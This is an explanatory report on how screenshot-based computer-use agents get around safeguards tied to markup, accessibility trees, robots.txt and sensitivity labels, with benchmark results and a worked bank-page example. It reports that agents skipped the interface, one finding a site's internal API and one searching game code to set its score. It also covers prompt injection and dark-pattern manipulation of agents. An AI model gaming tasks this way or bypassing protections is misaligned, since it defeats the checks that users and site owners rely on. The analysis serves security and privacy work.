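# Do structured-data safeguards survive agents that perceive through pixels?

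## How agents see and operate a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by clicking, tapping and typing in a graphical interface, as a person would. For example, a user can ask it to book a flight or file an expense claim, and the agent works through the relevant windows until it has finished. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all offer such agents.

Many agents view the screen through screenshots. This matters for security and privacy because developers attach much of the protection in software to the structured layer, the machine-readable description that programs keep of their interface. This layer includes a web page's markup, the accessibility tree that screen readers use, and the application programming interfaces (APIs) through which one program calls another. An agent that works from screenshots may never read the safeguards there, such as an attribute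 that marks a field as sensitive or a permission on an API. How much this weakens a safeguard depends on how the software turns the structured layer into an image and how it handles the agent's clicks.

### From markup to pixels

A web page arrives as markup, which is text with tags that name the parts of the page. The browser parses it into the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree with a node for each element and its attributes. It then applies the style rules, calculates the position and size of every box (the layout step), and draws text, borders and images as pixels. A phone or desktop app usually has no markup. Its code creates view objects for buttons, lists and text fields, and a toolkit lays them out and draws them in much the same way.

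Each window is drawn as its own image. The compositor, a part of the operating system, stacks these images in order, blends any transparent regions and sends the result to the display. An ordinary screenshot of the whole screen is a copy of that combined image, in which a button is only a patch of colour with some letters on it.

The earliest graphical programs had no structured description of their interfaces. As Bigham recounts in *HIDAgent* (2026), they drew components directly onto the screen, recorded their positions, and searched those positions to find what the user had clicked. Toolkits replaced this bookkeeping with widgets, reusable objects that carry a state (pressed, disabled) and a value. Platforms then exposed those objects to other programs through the DOM on the web and accessibility APIs elsewhere. The accessibility tree lists each element's role, name, value and state, usually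 with its position and the actions it supports. It omits most of the DOM's attributes and, when developers have marked up the interface correctly, decorative elements.

The DOM contains much that a screenshot doesn't show, including where a link leads, what type a form field has, and text that is hidden or below the fold. A password field's DOM node holds the characters that the screen displays as dots. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) points out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without revealing whether it belongs to an enabled button, or what change on the screen would confirm that pressing the button had worked.

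The picture has its own advantages. It shows the lines of a chart, the words inside a photograph, which window covers which, and anything drawn on a canvas, a free drawing area that the DOM records as a single element. It also matches what a person sees, whereas the quality of the structured layer depends on the developer's labelling. Bigham cites surveys in which more than 90% of iOS screens, Android screens and web pages had at least one metadata error.

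### The agent loop

An agent that works from screenshots repeats one short cycle. Google's *Computer use*, the developer documentation for its Gemini models, sets it out in four steps:

1. The developer's program captures the screen and sends the image to the model with the user's request.
2. The model returns an action. In a flight search this might be a click at x = 450, y = 120, with a note that the click is meant for the search box.
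3. The program carries out the action. Gemini gives positions on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 whatever the size of the screen, so for a browser window of 1440 by 900 pixels the program converts the point to (648, 108) and clicks there.
4. The program captures the screen again and returns the new image, and the model picks its next action.

Typing follows the same pattern. Google's sample code clicks the field, selects and deletes its contents, and types the model's text. The model's reply may also include a safety decision that allows the action, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation, but the developer's program has to act on that decision.

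Step 3 is input injection, in which software generates the click instead of a person. The browser or operating system finds the element at the click's coordinates and sends the event to it, as it would for a real mouse. The agent's action therefore passes through the structured layer even if its perception does not, so a disabled "Send" button does not respond to an injected click.

The agent can't see what changes between screenshots. If a menu closes or a list reorders itself after a screenshot, the click lands on whatever has moved into place. This is more likely to happen at some point in a long task. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) counted an average of 318 tool calls per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long office and everyday tasks, compared with about 30 on the benchmark's predecessor.

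### Five ways to build an agent

Screenshots are one option among several. The designs differ in what the model perceives and in the access they need.

| Architecture | What the model perceives | How it acts | Access it needs | Why developers choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-only | Screenshots | Clicks at coordinates, keystrokes | Screen capture and input injection; on macOS, the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions | Works on any app a person can see |
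| DOM-reading | A web page's elements, attributes and text | Events on a chosen element, or scripts in the page | A browser extension's site permissions, or an automation connection to the browser | Exact targets on the web |
| Accessibility-tree-reading | Roles, names, values and states | Native actions such as "press" | The Accessibility permission on macOS; an enabled accessibility service on Android | Exact targets in native apps, and a way to check results |
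| Hybrid | Screenshots plus the DOM or the accessibility tree | Native actions or coordinates | The permissions of both routes | One source covers the gaps in the other |
| Direct function calls | Only the data that a function returns | Named functions with arguments | A key, token or grant from the service or operating system | Fast and predictable where a function exists |

The method in the last row works only if somebody has written the function first. Android's AppFunctions, for example, lets an app offer functions to an agent, but developers have to write them. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) writes that the commercial reason for operating the screen is that developers need not build a separate integration for every application. Permissions are not much of an obstacle on a desktop, since an ordinary Windows program can capture the screen and inject input without prompting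 the user.

"Pixel-only" describes how the model sees the screen, but the program around the model may have much wider access. Google's sample code controls the browser through Playwright, an automation library that can read the whole DOM, but passes only the screenshot to the model. A developer could have the program check the element under the pointer before each click without changing the model.

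Where an agent runs also affects what it can reach. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three setups. An agent in a browser extension has access to the user's open tabs and logged-in sessions. One that starts a clean browser on the user's machine has none of the user's cookies but can still reach local files. One that runs in a remote sandbox has access to neither, though OpenAI's Operator let users log in during a session and could keep that login for later ones. The paper also warns that a hybrid agent gives attackers more than one channel for prompt injection, which means planting text or images so that a model takes them for instructions.

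### Accessibility first, vision as fallback

Tactile, an open-source tool layer from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a detailed example of the hybrid design. It sits between an existing agent and the desktop and lists the targets the agent could act on. Each entry records what the target is, where it is, what actions it supports and which source the information came from.

Tactile starts with the accessibility tree. If the tree offers an enabled "Send" button with a native press action, Tactile invokes that action without using coordinates. If the tree has no useful entry but the word is visible, Tactile finds it by optical character recognition (OCR) and clicks the centre of the text. For canvases, video timelines and remote desktops, it falls back on the model's own vision. After each action that should change something, it checks again for the result, such as whether a dialog has closed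 or a field's value has changed. In one recorded Zoom session, the list held 52 candidates at the start and 468 elements once a date picker was open, so a good part of the engineering goes into filtering.

Liu and colleagues tested the layer with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on desktop tasks in the style of macOSWorld, a benchmark for Apple computers. With the layer, the share of tasks Codex completed within 100 steps rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain in percentage points was larger in apps that exposed good accessibility data (45.2% to 55.3%) than in those that did not (27.8% to 33.3%), as one would expect if the structure itself was helping.

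A second comparison, on 96 tasks with four agents, deserves less weight because it takes the best result for each task from three settings, one of which is the baseline agent without Tactile. The score therefore cannot fall below the baseline, and the best of three attempts would beat a single attempt by luck alone. The researchers label the score an upper bound.

### An agent outside the device

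HIDAgent, by contrast, doesn't use the structured layer at all and runs no software on the machine it controls. HID stands for human interface device, the standard that keyboards and mice use to communicate with computers. Jeffrey Bigham of Carnegie Mellon University built the toolkit from three off-the-shelf parts costing less than $30 in total. A video adapter captures the target's HDMI output, and a small microcontroller plugs into the target and acts as a keyboard and mouse. A serial link connects the microcontroller to a second computer, where the agent runs.

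Most of the difficulty came from the mouse. A mouse reports relative movement, and operating systems speed up or slow down the pointer, so the toolkit cannot send the pointer directly to a position. Instead, it pushes the pointer into the top-left corner, where it can go no further, then moves it a known distance and compares two captured frames to see where it went. It splits longer movements into ten-pixel steps to avoid acceleration. The microcontroller also pauses between commands, because the target devices mishandled input that arrived faster than a person could produce it.

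The target devices needed little set-up. An iPhone needed two accessibility settings, AssistiveTouch and Full Keyboard Access, to accept the input, but it sent out video without any set-up. Android showed a dialog asking to allow video mirroring. Mac and Windows opened keyboard set-up windows that Bigham could dismiss or ignore. A person attaching a monitor and a keyboard would go through the same steps, and none of them specifically authorizes an agent. Bigham notes that the agent would still need the password on a locked machine. He also expects that the device could bring automation to computers whose owners have forbidden it, such as school-issued laptops.

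It performed poorly as an assistant. In informal trials on four operating systems, Claude and a smaller local model each completed some steps of simple tasks, but both often missed their targets on large desktop screens. These failures were due to the models' limits, and models have improved since.

### What the main products use

According to Google's documentation, its system takes screenshots of browsers, phones and desktops and returns coordinates and text. It began in October 2025 as a separate model for browsers. By June 2026, Google had made it a built-in tool of a general-purpose model, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*.

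Anthropic's computer-use tool works the same way. Bigham adapted the company's sample code for HIDAgent, and the requests he had to handle were for a screenshot, a left click, typed text, key combinations, mouse movement and a pause. None of them refers to an element of a page. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's Operator as likewise taking a screenshot and choosing its action from that. OpenAI's tool is now similar enough to Anthropic's that OpenAI could compare the safety of rival models in one generic program based on both, in its September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. *A11y-CUA Dataset* also groups Microsoft Copilot with these agents, which point, click and type like a sighted user, though it describes the group as a whole as using the DOM or accessibility tree as well as pixels.

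These systems rely heavily on using a screen the way sighted users do. When the same researchers restricted Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to the keyboard, its success rate on 60 everyday tasks fell from 78.3% to 41.7%. With the view magnified to 150%, it fell to 28.3%.

### How well they work

The most basic skill is finding the spot on a crowded screen that matches a description. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this on high-resolution images of professional software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% without tools, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's earlier model. Misplaced clicks like HIDAgent's should now be much rarer. This weakens one argument for Tactile, that structure helps an agent click accurately, but not the argument that structure lets an agent check its work.

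Pixels alone are nearly enough for short desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without the accessibility tree or coding actions. The best system of any design reached 90.2%.

OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim from messy receipts, trace the orders through email and a bank account, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains the two measures in use. The partial score is the average share of a task's checkpoints that an agent satisfies, and the strict score counts only tasks in which it satisfies all of them. The table combines the benchmark's original results with OpenAI's figures and those Steel.dev collects on its leaderboard.

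| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Full benchmark, June 2026 | XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | not given | Subset that runs without internet access | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not given | Same subset | OpenAI |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Run by Simular, a co-author of the benchmark | Steel.dev |
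| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Run by Anthropic with modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |

The different conditions make the order of the top rows unreliable. The rise since June is too large to put down to them.

Newer models still appear on Agents' Last Exam, a set of more than 1,000 professional tasks. Agents carry out the tasks through both a graphical interface and a terminal, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1 lists GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 0.6 points on that leaderboard, but OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead at launch, as Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

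Researchers disagree about why agents fail on long tasks. XLANG Lab concluded that agents could handle basic control of the interface but lost track of constraints, missed new information and skipped the final check. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) counters that the agents often avoided the interface altogether. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 ran a script to read the site's source code, found the internal API and sent the reservation straight to it. Steelman Labs sells a vision-first agent, so it has an interest in making this argument, and the 86% on short tasks suggests that models can click well enough when they have to. Still, its examples are specific, and they cast doubt on the idea that agents are confined to pixels. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but used its ordinary typing action to enter a command that searched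 the game's code for a way to set the score. An agent that perceives only screenshots can still open a terminal, type commands and read the structured layer off the screen.

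## When a safeguard applies to an agent that sees only pixels

A safeguard attached to the structured layer does not bind a pixel-only agent if three things are true:

1. Software enforces the safeguard, or chooses to honour it, only at the structured layer.
2. The same information or control is available through the rendered screen.
3. Nothing between the screen and the agent enforces the rule.

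All three can hold in an ordinary app. Klarna, a payments company, shows customers their bank account numbers in its Android app. *Lock the Door But Keep the Window Open* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the app marks this part of the screen with a flag called accessibilityDataSensitive. Android then returns an empty value instead of the text to any accessibility service that Google Play has not approved as a genuine accessibility tool. But the app still draws the number on the screen, so an agent can read it from a screenshot unless another protection blocks the capture.

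If the premises are true of a safeguard, the conclusion follows, but each premise is false for some common safeguards.

### Enforced and advisory safeguards

Klarna's flag is an enforced safeguard because Android withholds the text and the service requesting it cannot override this. An advisory safeguard states what its author wants but leaves compliance to the reader. The best-known example is robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. The standard for it, RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that they are "not a form of access authorization", so a crawler that ignores the file still gets the page.

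Advisory rules don't bind any agent, but an agent that reads markup may find a request there and comply with it, while one that sees only pixels will miss any request that isn't displayed. A developer who wants to fix this can do so fairly easily by having the program around the model fetch the rule and pass it on as text.

Enforced safeguards also cover only particular programs and routes. According to Android Developers' *Enhancing Android Security*, the accessibilityDataSensitive attribute stops accessibility services from reading or interacting with a marked element unless they have declared themselves accessibility tools. Google Play rejects apps that make this declaration falsely. The attribute doesn't change the image drawn on the screen. Android Developers lists reading a window's content and taking a screenshot as separate capabilities, and an accessibility service has to declare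 each one.

### Where the premises fail

Some attributes change what the browser or app draws. The simplest example is `type="password"` in a web page's markup. MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers, explains that a password field obscures its content so that people near the user can't read it.

Android has another flag, content sensitivity, that is easily confused with accessibilityDataSensitive. If an app marks an element as content-sensitive, Android treats the whole window as secure while another program is recording or sharing the screen, and leaves it out of the recording. According to mrulhania's change to Android's source documentation, *update java doc for CONTENT_SENSITIVITY_AUTO &amp; FLAG_SECURE*, the system also applies this rule automatically, using the autofill hints that apps provide for fields such as passwords and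 card numbers. Because accessibilityDataSensitive protects only the accessibility tree, a developer who sets it alone may believe that a balance is hidden from software when any program with a screenshot can read it.

An agent can reveal some information that the screen leaves out by clicking the eye icon beside a password field or opening the browser's developer tools. "Available through the rendered screen" therefore has to include anything a few clicks would bring up.

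The operating system and the agent's own software can both keep content out of the agent's screenshots. Android can leave out a secure window, as Android Developers' *Secure sensitive activities* describes. When Claude starts controlling a computer through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the software hides apps that the user has not approved and leaves the terminal window out of the screenshots. These controls work on whole apps or windows. Once the user has approved an app, Claude can see anything visible in it, including other people's private information, according to Anthropic's *Computer use safety*.

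An agent's software can also redact secrets from text but not from screenshots. Browser Use, an open-source framework for web agents, lets a model enter a password by giving only the password's name. It removes the password itself from text returned to the model, even if the password is reversed or encoded differently. However, Browser Use's *Sensitive data* states that "Screenshots are not redacted". If the agent types a secret into a field that doesn't mask its contents, the model receives the secret as an image.

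Developers can get finer control by using structured data to decide which parts of a screenshot an agent sees. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes a system that starts with a fully masked screenshot and uncovers only the regions that fixed rules, applied to the accessibility tree, mark as trusted. The system was designed to keep an attacker's text away from the model that plans the agent's actions, but other safeguards could use the same method. The rules have to run somewhere the agent can't avoid. Against an external agent such as HIDAgent, a protection would have an effect only if it altered the video signal or if the owner of the agent's computer chose to install it.

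### Agents with more than one view

Many agents are hybrid, and they may become more common. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models access to code, the accessibility tree and the screen. With this setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 3.75 points higher on OSWorld 2.0's partial measure than it had on the official leaderboard, where most systems work from screenshots. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the accessibility tree, because the agent could also run code.

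Like Tactile, the agent can fall back on the picture when the accessibility tree doesn't give it enough information. This matters for safeguards because an agent built this way would treat an element that Android has deliberately blanked like one that a developer forgot to label, and look at the picture instead. It can therefore bypass a safeguard without anyone intending it to. To keep information from a hybrid agent, a safeguard has to work on every channel the agent can use.

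Pixel-only operation still matters. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of desktop, mobile and web tasks, uses only screenshots for its main results.

### Reading and acting

The argument is stronger for reading than for acting. An agent can read a balance from the picture alone, but it has to click to send money, and the app's own rules still apply to injected clicks.

A pixel-only agent can be more constrained than one that works on the DOM. If a form field has a maximum length of 20 characters, an agent typing into it can't exceed that limit, but a script that writes directly to the field can insert 50. The server should check the length again in either case.

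*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the systems that receive an agent's actions can't reliably distinguish them from the user's. A rule that applies only to software, such as "only the customer may press this button," therefore can't be enforced unless something checks who is pressing the button.

A filter also cannot judge an action by its type. Seip and colleagues note that a click is harmless in form, but its effect depends on what is under the pointer. The same instruction, "click at this point", might open a menu or confirm a payment.

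### A bank page, item by item

Suppose a bank offers the same account page on its website and in its Android app. The page has a password field for confirming transfers, already filled in by a password manager. It also shows the balance, which the app marks with accessibilityDataSensitive. A paragraph hidden by the page's styling contains a request that automated tools not start transfers. The page also includes a DRM-protected video. The bank's server refuses transfers above £1,000 a day. The app has not marked its window as secure.

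| Item | DOM-reading agent (website) | Tree-reading agent | Pixel-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked password | Can read the characters with a script | Normally gets dots | Sees dots |
| Balance marked sensitive | Reads it, since websites have no such flag | Gets an empty value in the app, reads it on the website | Reads it in both |
| Hidden paragraph | Reads it and can ignore it | Depends on how the page hides it | Never sees it |
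| DRM-protected video | Finds the player, not the picture | Finds the player's controls | Gets a blank area if the system protects the video from capture |
| Transfer limit on the server | Cannot exceed it | Cannot exceed it | Cannot exceed it |

A password is safest from an agent that sees only pixels. In a test reported in *Passwords Are Meant to Be Secret* (2024), a script in a login page copied the password from its field before the browser submitted the form. One of the paper's designs prevents this by putting a random placeholder in the field. The browser substitutes the real password only when it sends the request, after checking that the request is going to the right site. An agent that reads the DOM would then find only the placeholder.

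The dots that mask a password are less dependable in the accessibility tree. On the website of Varo, a US bank, Xu and colleagues found a script that briefly exposed each character as the user typed it, so a program reading the tree could piece the password together. Varo's app gives accessibility services the words "user balance" in place of the balance, while the website gives them the actual figure.

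The hidden paragraph is advisory, so none of the three agents has to follow it. It disappears from the accessibility tree if the page hides it by removing it from the layout, but stays in the tree if the page only prints it in the background colour.

The server's limit works because it doesn't depend on how the request was made. It restricts only the amount, so an agent that has misunderstood its instructions can still send £1,000 to the wrong person. If the bank had set the limit per transfer instead of per day, the agent could do this repeatedly.

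### The objection that people could always read the screen

In some cases, nothing is lost when the customer's agent reads the balance, because the customer could always read it. For example, if the customer asks for the balance, and a model on the customer's own laptop reads it from a screenshot and then deletes the image, it is hard to say what harm the flag would have prevented.

Google introduced the flag to stop malicious apps from reading financial details on the screen, not to hide the balance from the customer. Password masking is meant to stop people looking over the user's shoulder from reading the password. A pixel-only agent is a program, but it sees only what an onlooker would see, so masking works against it and the flag does not. Whether the flag's failure matters depends on what happens to the screen image.

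An agent that works from screenshots collects far more than a person would. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 241 agent tasks on phones and PCs, which produced 4,080 screenshots, or about 17 per task. A person checking a balance may barely notice a message that appears at the top of the screen, but the screenshot includes it in full. *CAPED* (2026), a proposed privacy filter for phone agents, targets this kind of incidental exposure.

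Many agents send screenshots to a remote model. A user can't ask that model which parts of a screenshot to hide without first sending it the screenshot, so CAPED makes the decision on the phone.

The company that runs the model may also keep the images. Anthropic deletes them within 30 days by default, according to its *What Personal Data May Be Processed by Computer Use?* For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI keeps screenshots in the conversation history until the user deletes them, and authorized staff and service providers may be able to view them. OpenAI does not capture passwords that users type while they control the browser.

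The user's consent isn't enough when the screen shows someone else's information. Whittaker (2026) makes this argument about the messaging app Signal in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*. If one person's assistant captures a chat, it captures the other person's messages too. Signal now blocks screenshots on iOS 27, and on Android when it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen. Whittaker also complains that Apple and Google document their assistants poorly, so Signal's account of what the assistants collect rests partly on its own investigations.

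Finally, a web page can manipulate an agent, though the evidence is mixed on whether agents are easier to manipulate than people. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-selected delivery upgrade. On 600 generated tasks, the patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, compared with 31% for people. The gap also appeared on 100 tasks from real websites. However, *SusBench* (2025) found five agents and 29 people about equally good at avoiding such designs. Both studies used models from 2025, so neither settles how current agents compare with people.

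Even if an agent is no more gullible than its user, fooling it can have larger consequences. A trick that fools one customer may fail on a more careful one, but a trick that fools a model used by a million customers is likely to work for many of them.

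## Markup attributes, usage labels and crawler instructions

HTML has several attributes that specify who or what should read part of a page. A screenshot preserves an attribute's effect only if the attribute changes how the browser draws the page.

| Markup | Purpose | Who acts on it | What a screenshot shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `type="password"` | Stops onlookers from reading a password | The browser | Dots |
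| `hidden` | Leaves out an element that isn't relevant at the moment | The browser | Nothing |
| `aria-hidden="true"` | Keeps decoration away from screen readers | The browser, which drops the element from the accessibility tree | The element, as usual |
| `autocomplete="off"` | Asks software not to fill in or remember a field | The browser and password managers, some of which ignore it | The field and whatever is in it |
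| `rel="nofollow"` | Asks search engines not to count a link as an endorsement | Search engines | An ordinary link |
| `data-nosnippet` | Keeps text out of the excerpts in Google's search results | Google Search | The text |

A pixel-only agent doesn't see `nofollow`, `data-nosnippet` or the page-level `nosnippet`. This does little harm, because none of them is meant to stop a visitor from reading the page.

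The `autocomplete` attribute matters more because it can also describe a field's contents. For example, the value `cc-number` marks a field for a card number, so a program that reads the markup could redact the digits before a model receives them. A screenshot shows the digits without the attribute, so a filter would have to recognise the card number by its appearance.

Text in a `hidden` element is still in the DOM, so if a shop puts its wholesale prices there, any agent that reads the DOM can collect them. Attackers also use hidden text to pass instructions to such agents.

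### Password masking

As in the bank example, masking a password with dots lets a pixel-only agent see only its length, but a script that reads the DOM can still read the password. Apple's *Test that input-security*, a test page for browsers, has a password field with the value "hunter2" in plain text in its markup. A browser passes the test if it obscures that text on the screen.

Sites can mask other fields too. Wufoo, a company that makes online forms, describes a style rule called `-webkit-text-security` that turns ordinary text into dots in Safari, Opera and Chrome. A tax office could use it to mask an identity number. This would hide the number from a pixel-only agent, but a filter that searches the markup for `type="password"` would let it through.

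The protection is weaker on phones. Wufoo notes that many browsers briefly show each character as the user types it on an on-screen keypad. An agent that takes one screenshot after the user finishes would capture at most the last character, but software that records the screen continuously could collect the whole password.

Masking a field helps only if someone other than the agent fills it in. If the agent types the password, the model or the program around it already has the password. In Edge for Business, its browser for companies, Microsoft therefore restricts access earlier. Agent Mode, which carries out tasks on websites, can't use saved passwords or payment methods, according to Microsoft's *Protect your enterprise from shadow AI and more* (2026).

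### Robots.txt and user-directed agents

Robots.txt is separate from the pages it covers, so an agent that works from screenshots sees it only by visiting the file's address. Site owners can use it to set different rules for each named crawler. In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 websites, about 13% had rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*.

The standard contains a request that crawlers honour the file, but only a vague definition of a crawler. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) points out that the standard describes crawlers only as "automatic clients" and leaves the rest to context. The standard's stated concern is the inconvenience to a site when a crawler visits all of its addresses. An agent that looks up one train time for a user is automatic but causes no such inconvenience, and AI companies disagree about whether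 the rules apply to such agents.

OpenAI's ChatGPT-User program opens web pages when users ask questions. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because a user initiates them. PPC Land reports that an earlier version of the documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the programs that followed robots.txt.

Around the start of April 2026, Google added Google-Agent to its documentation, as TollBit's *Google Just Told the Web What's Coming* (2026) reported. Agents running on Google's servers, such as Project Mariner, identify themselves as Google-Agent when they navigate websites and perform actions. Google classes Google-Agent as a user-triggered fetcher and says that such fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules", but the crawlers that build its search index always respect the file when they crawl automatically.

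Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages in response to users' questions. This promise covers only crawlers and fetchers. Anthropic treats Claude-Agent, the browsers it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks, separately, so a rule against Claude-User may not stop an agent that operates a browser.

Perplexity, an AI search company, says that its Perplexity-User generally ignores robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. In August 2025, Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services to websites, had already accused Perplexity of changing its crawlers' identity and network when a site blocked them, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Perplexity replied that an agent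 working for a user is not a bot, as the title of Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* indicates.

Search Engine Journal explains the reasoning behind Google's policy by comparing an agent to a browser. Chrome opens any address a person types, whatever robots.txt says, so an agent acting for that person may do the same. This is convincing for a single page, but less so if a user asks for the cheapest of 400 hotels and the agent opens all 400 websites, or every page of a large booking site. No person would do that by hand, and the load on the booking site would be about the same as from a crawler.

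TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that about 15% of the AI page-fetchers it identified on the European sites in its report reached disallowed addresses in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their rules. These figures show that the file often fails to keep fetchers out, but they don't show that the companies broke a promise, because TollBit counts every visit to a disallowed address as a bypass, even if the operator has openly said it doesn't consider the rule binding.

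They also don't cover agents that don't identify themselves. An agent that works in the user's own browser normally sends the same identification as the browser, so a robots.txt rule has no agent name to match. Sites have trouble recognising these agents by other means too. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven browsing agents, and Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

Sites can block crawlers instead of relying on them to follow robots.txt, but this protection is limited. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare began blocking AI training and agent crawlers by default on pages with advertising, for domains new to its service. The block works even if a crawler's operator ignores robots.txt, but only on bots that Cloudflare recognises.

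Other signals concern how content is used after it has been fetched. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic began to recognise a machine-readable "no AI training" preference, based on a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. A rule in a site's robots.txt that names ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, takes priority over this preference. The preference doesn't forbid an agent to read the page for a user. But a screenshot of the page doesn't include it, so to honour the preference, a company that wanted to train on its agents' screenshots would have to record each page's address and look up the site's preference separately.

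### Sensitivity labels and usage rights

Companies can apply much stricter rules to their own documents. Many use Microsoft Purview, a set of data protection tools, to give files sensitivity labels such as "Confidential". A label may only add a header or footer, or it may also encrypt the file and set usage rights for each reader. The VIEW right lets someone open and read the document, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy from it, which Microsoft defines to include screen captures and summaries by AI apps.

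The encryption works against every kind of agent, because no program can display the text or read it through an API until the user has a licence from Microsoft's rights management service. The licence contains the decryption key and a list of the user's rights. After decrypting the document, the app must enforce the other restrictions itself. For example, Microsoft's *Usage restriction reference*, an older guide for developers, tells them to disable the Copy command for anyone without the EXTRACT right. Microsoft warns that apps differ in how they implement the rights and advises customers to test them.

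Suppose a lawyer can view a merger memo but can't copy from it because she lacks the EXTRACT right. Microsoft says that without this right, Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, finds the memo when she asks about the merger but returns only a link to it. If she opens the memo in Word, Copilot doesn't work there. Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft assistant, also requires the EXTRACT right.

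A company can also use a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, which restricts where sensitive data may go, to block Copilot from summarising labelled files that aren't encrypted. These policies used to cover only files in Microsoft's cloud storage, because Copilot's software looked up the label there. According to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, a copy of a Microsoft notice, the Office app now supplies the label, so a policy can cover files on the user's disk.

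Protection has gaps even when access goes through Microsoft's own services. Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams chats. Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks only the rights of the person who asks, so its answer can reveal part of a document to other members who aren't allowed to open it.

When another company's agent takes a screenshot of the open memo, it never requests the EXTRACT right. Microsoft's rules forbid the capture, but the app or browser showing the memo has to block it. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about data protection in Azure Information Protection*, which is now partly out of date, the company's rights management can stop many common screen capture tools on Windows, but no browser can prevent captures.

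Microsoft has since added this protection to Edge. The browser window turns black if someone tries to capture a protected email in Outlook on the web. Microsoft (2026) says that in August 2026 Edge also began to block captures of PDFs stored in Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint if the PDFs' labels withhold EXTRACT. The Next Web's *OneDrive will block screenshots of sensitive documents* reports that Chrome, Firefox and Safari will not enforce the PDF restriction, so a company that relies on it has to make its employees use Edge.

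Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can read some protected documents without the EXTRACT right too. Unless the company uses DLP in Edge, Copilot can refer to encrypted content in the active tab even if the user can only view it. So the lawyer who gets only a link from Copilot's search could open the memo in Edge and ask about it there. If a DLP policy protects the page, Copilot can't summarise it, according to Microsoft's *Copilot in Edge*. Microsoft says existing DLP policies will also apply to Agent Mode. *New in Edge for Business* (2026) announced a limited preview of agentic browsing in May.

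Some controls apply to the agent instead of the document. Microsoft's *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use* (2025) announced an agent that does research by operating a virtual computer, and Microsoft turned it on by default. *Researcher with Computer Use admin configuration* explains how administrators choose who may use the agent, which websites it may visit and whether it may draw on work data such as emails and files. These settings could keep the agent away from the merger memo, but only by also blocking the lawyer's other work files.

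Edge can also inspect the prompts employees type into certain AI tools and the files they upload, and block sensitive data. This doesn't help if a separate agent program captures the screen and sends the images straight to its model, because the data never passes through the browser's prompt box.

A label may still be visible in a screenshot. Microsoft notes that Office apps display the label's name and any header or footer, and Petri's *Microsoft Edge for Business Gets New Copilot Mode and Security Features* describes a watermark that Edge can lay over sensitive files and websites. A pixel-only agent may therefore see the word "Confidential" across the memo. But the word is only advice to the model, and the agent can't determine from it whether this user may copy the text.

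The label is also lost when an agent reads a labelled file from a screenshot and types a summary into a blank document. The summary then has no protection unless the company labels new documents by default or scans them for sensitive content. By contrast, when Copilot creates a document from a labelled file, it normally gives the new document the same label.

Microsoft concedes that no technology can fully stop people from sharing what they see, since they can photograph the screen or retype the text. It presents capture blocking mainly as a way to prevent accidents and carelessness. Agents make such accidents more likely because their screenshots also capture anything open beside the window the user asked about.

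### Provenance metadata and watermarks

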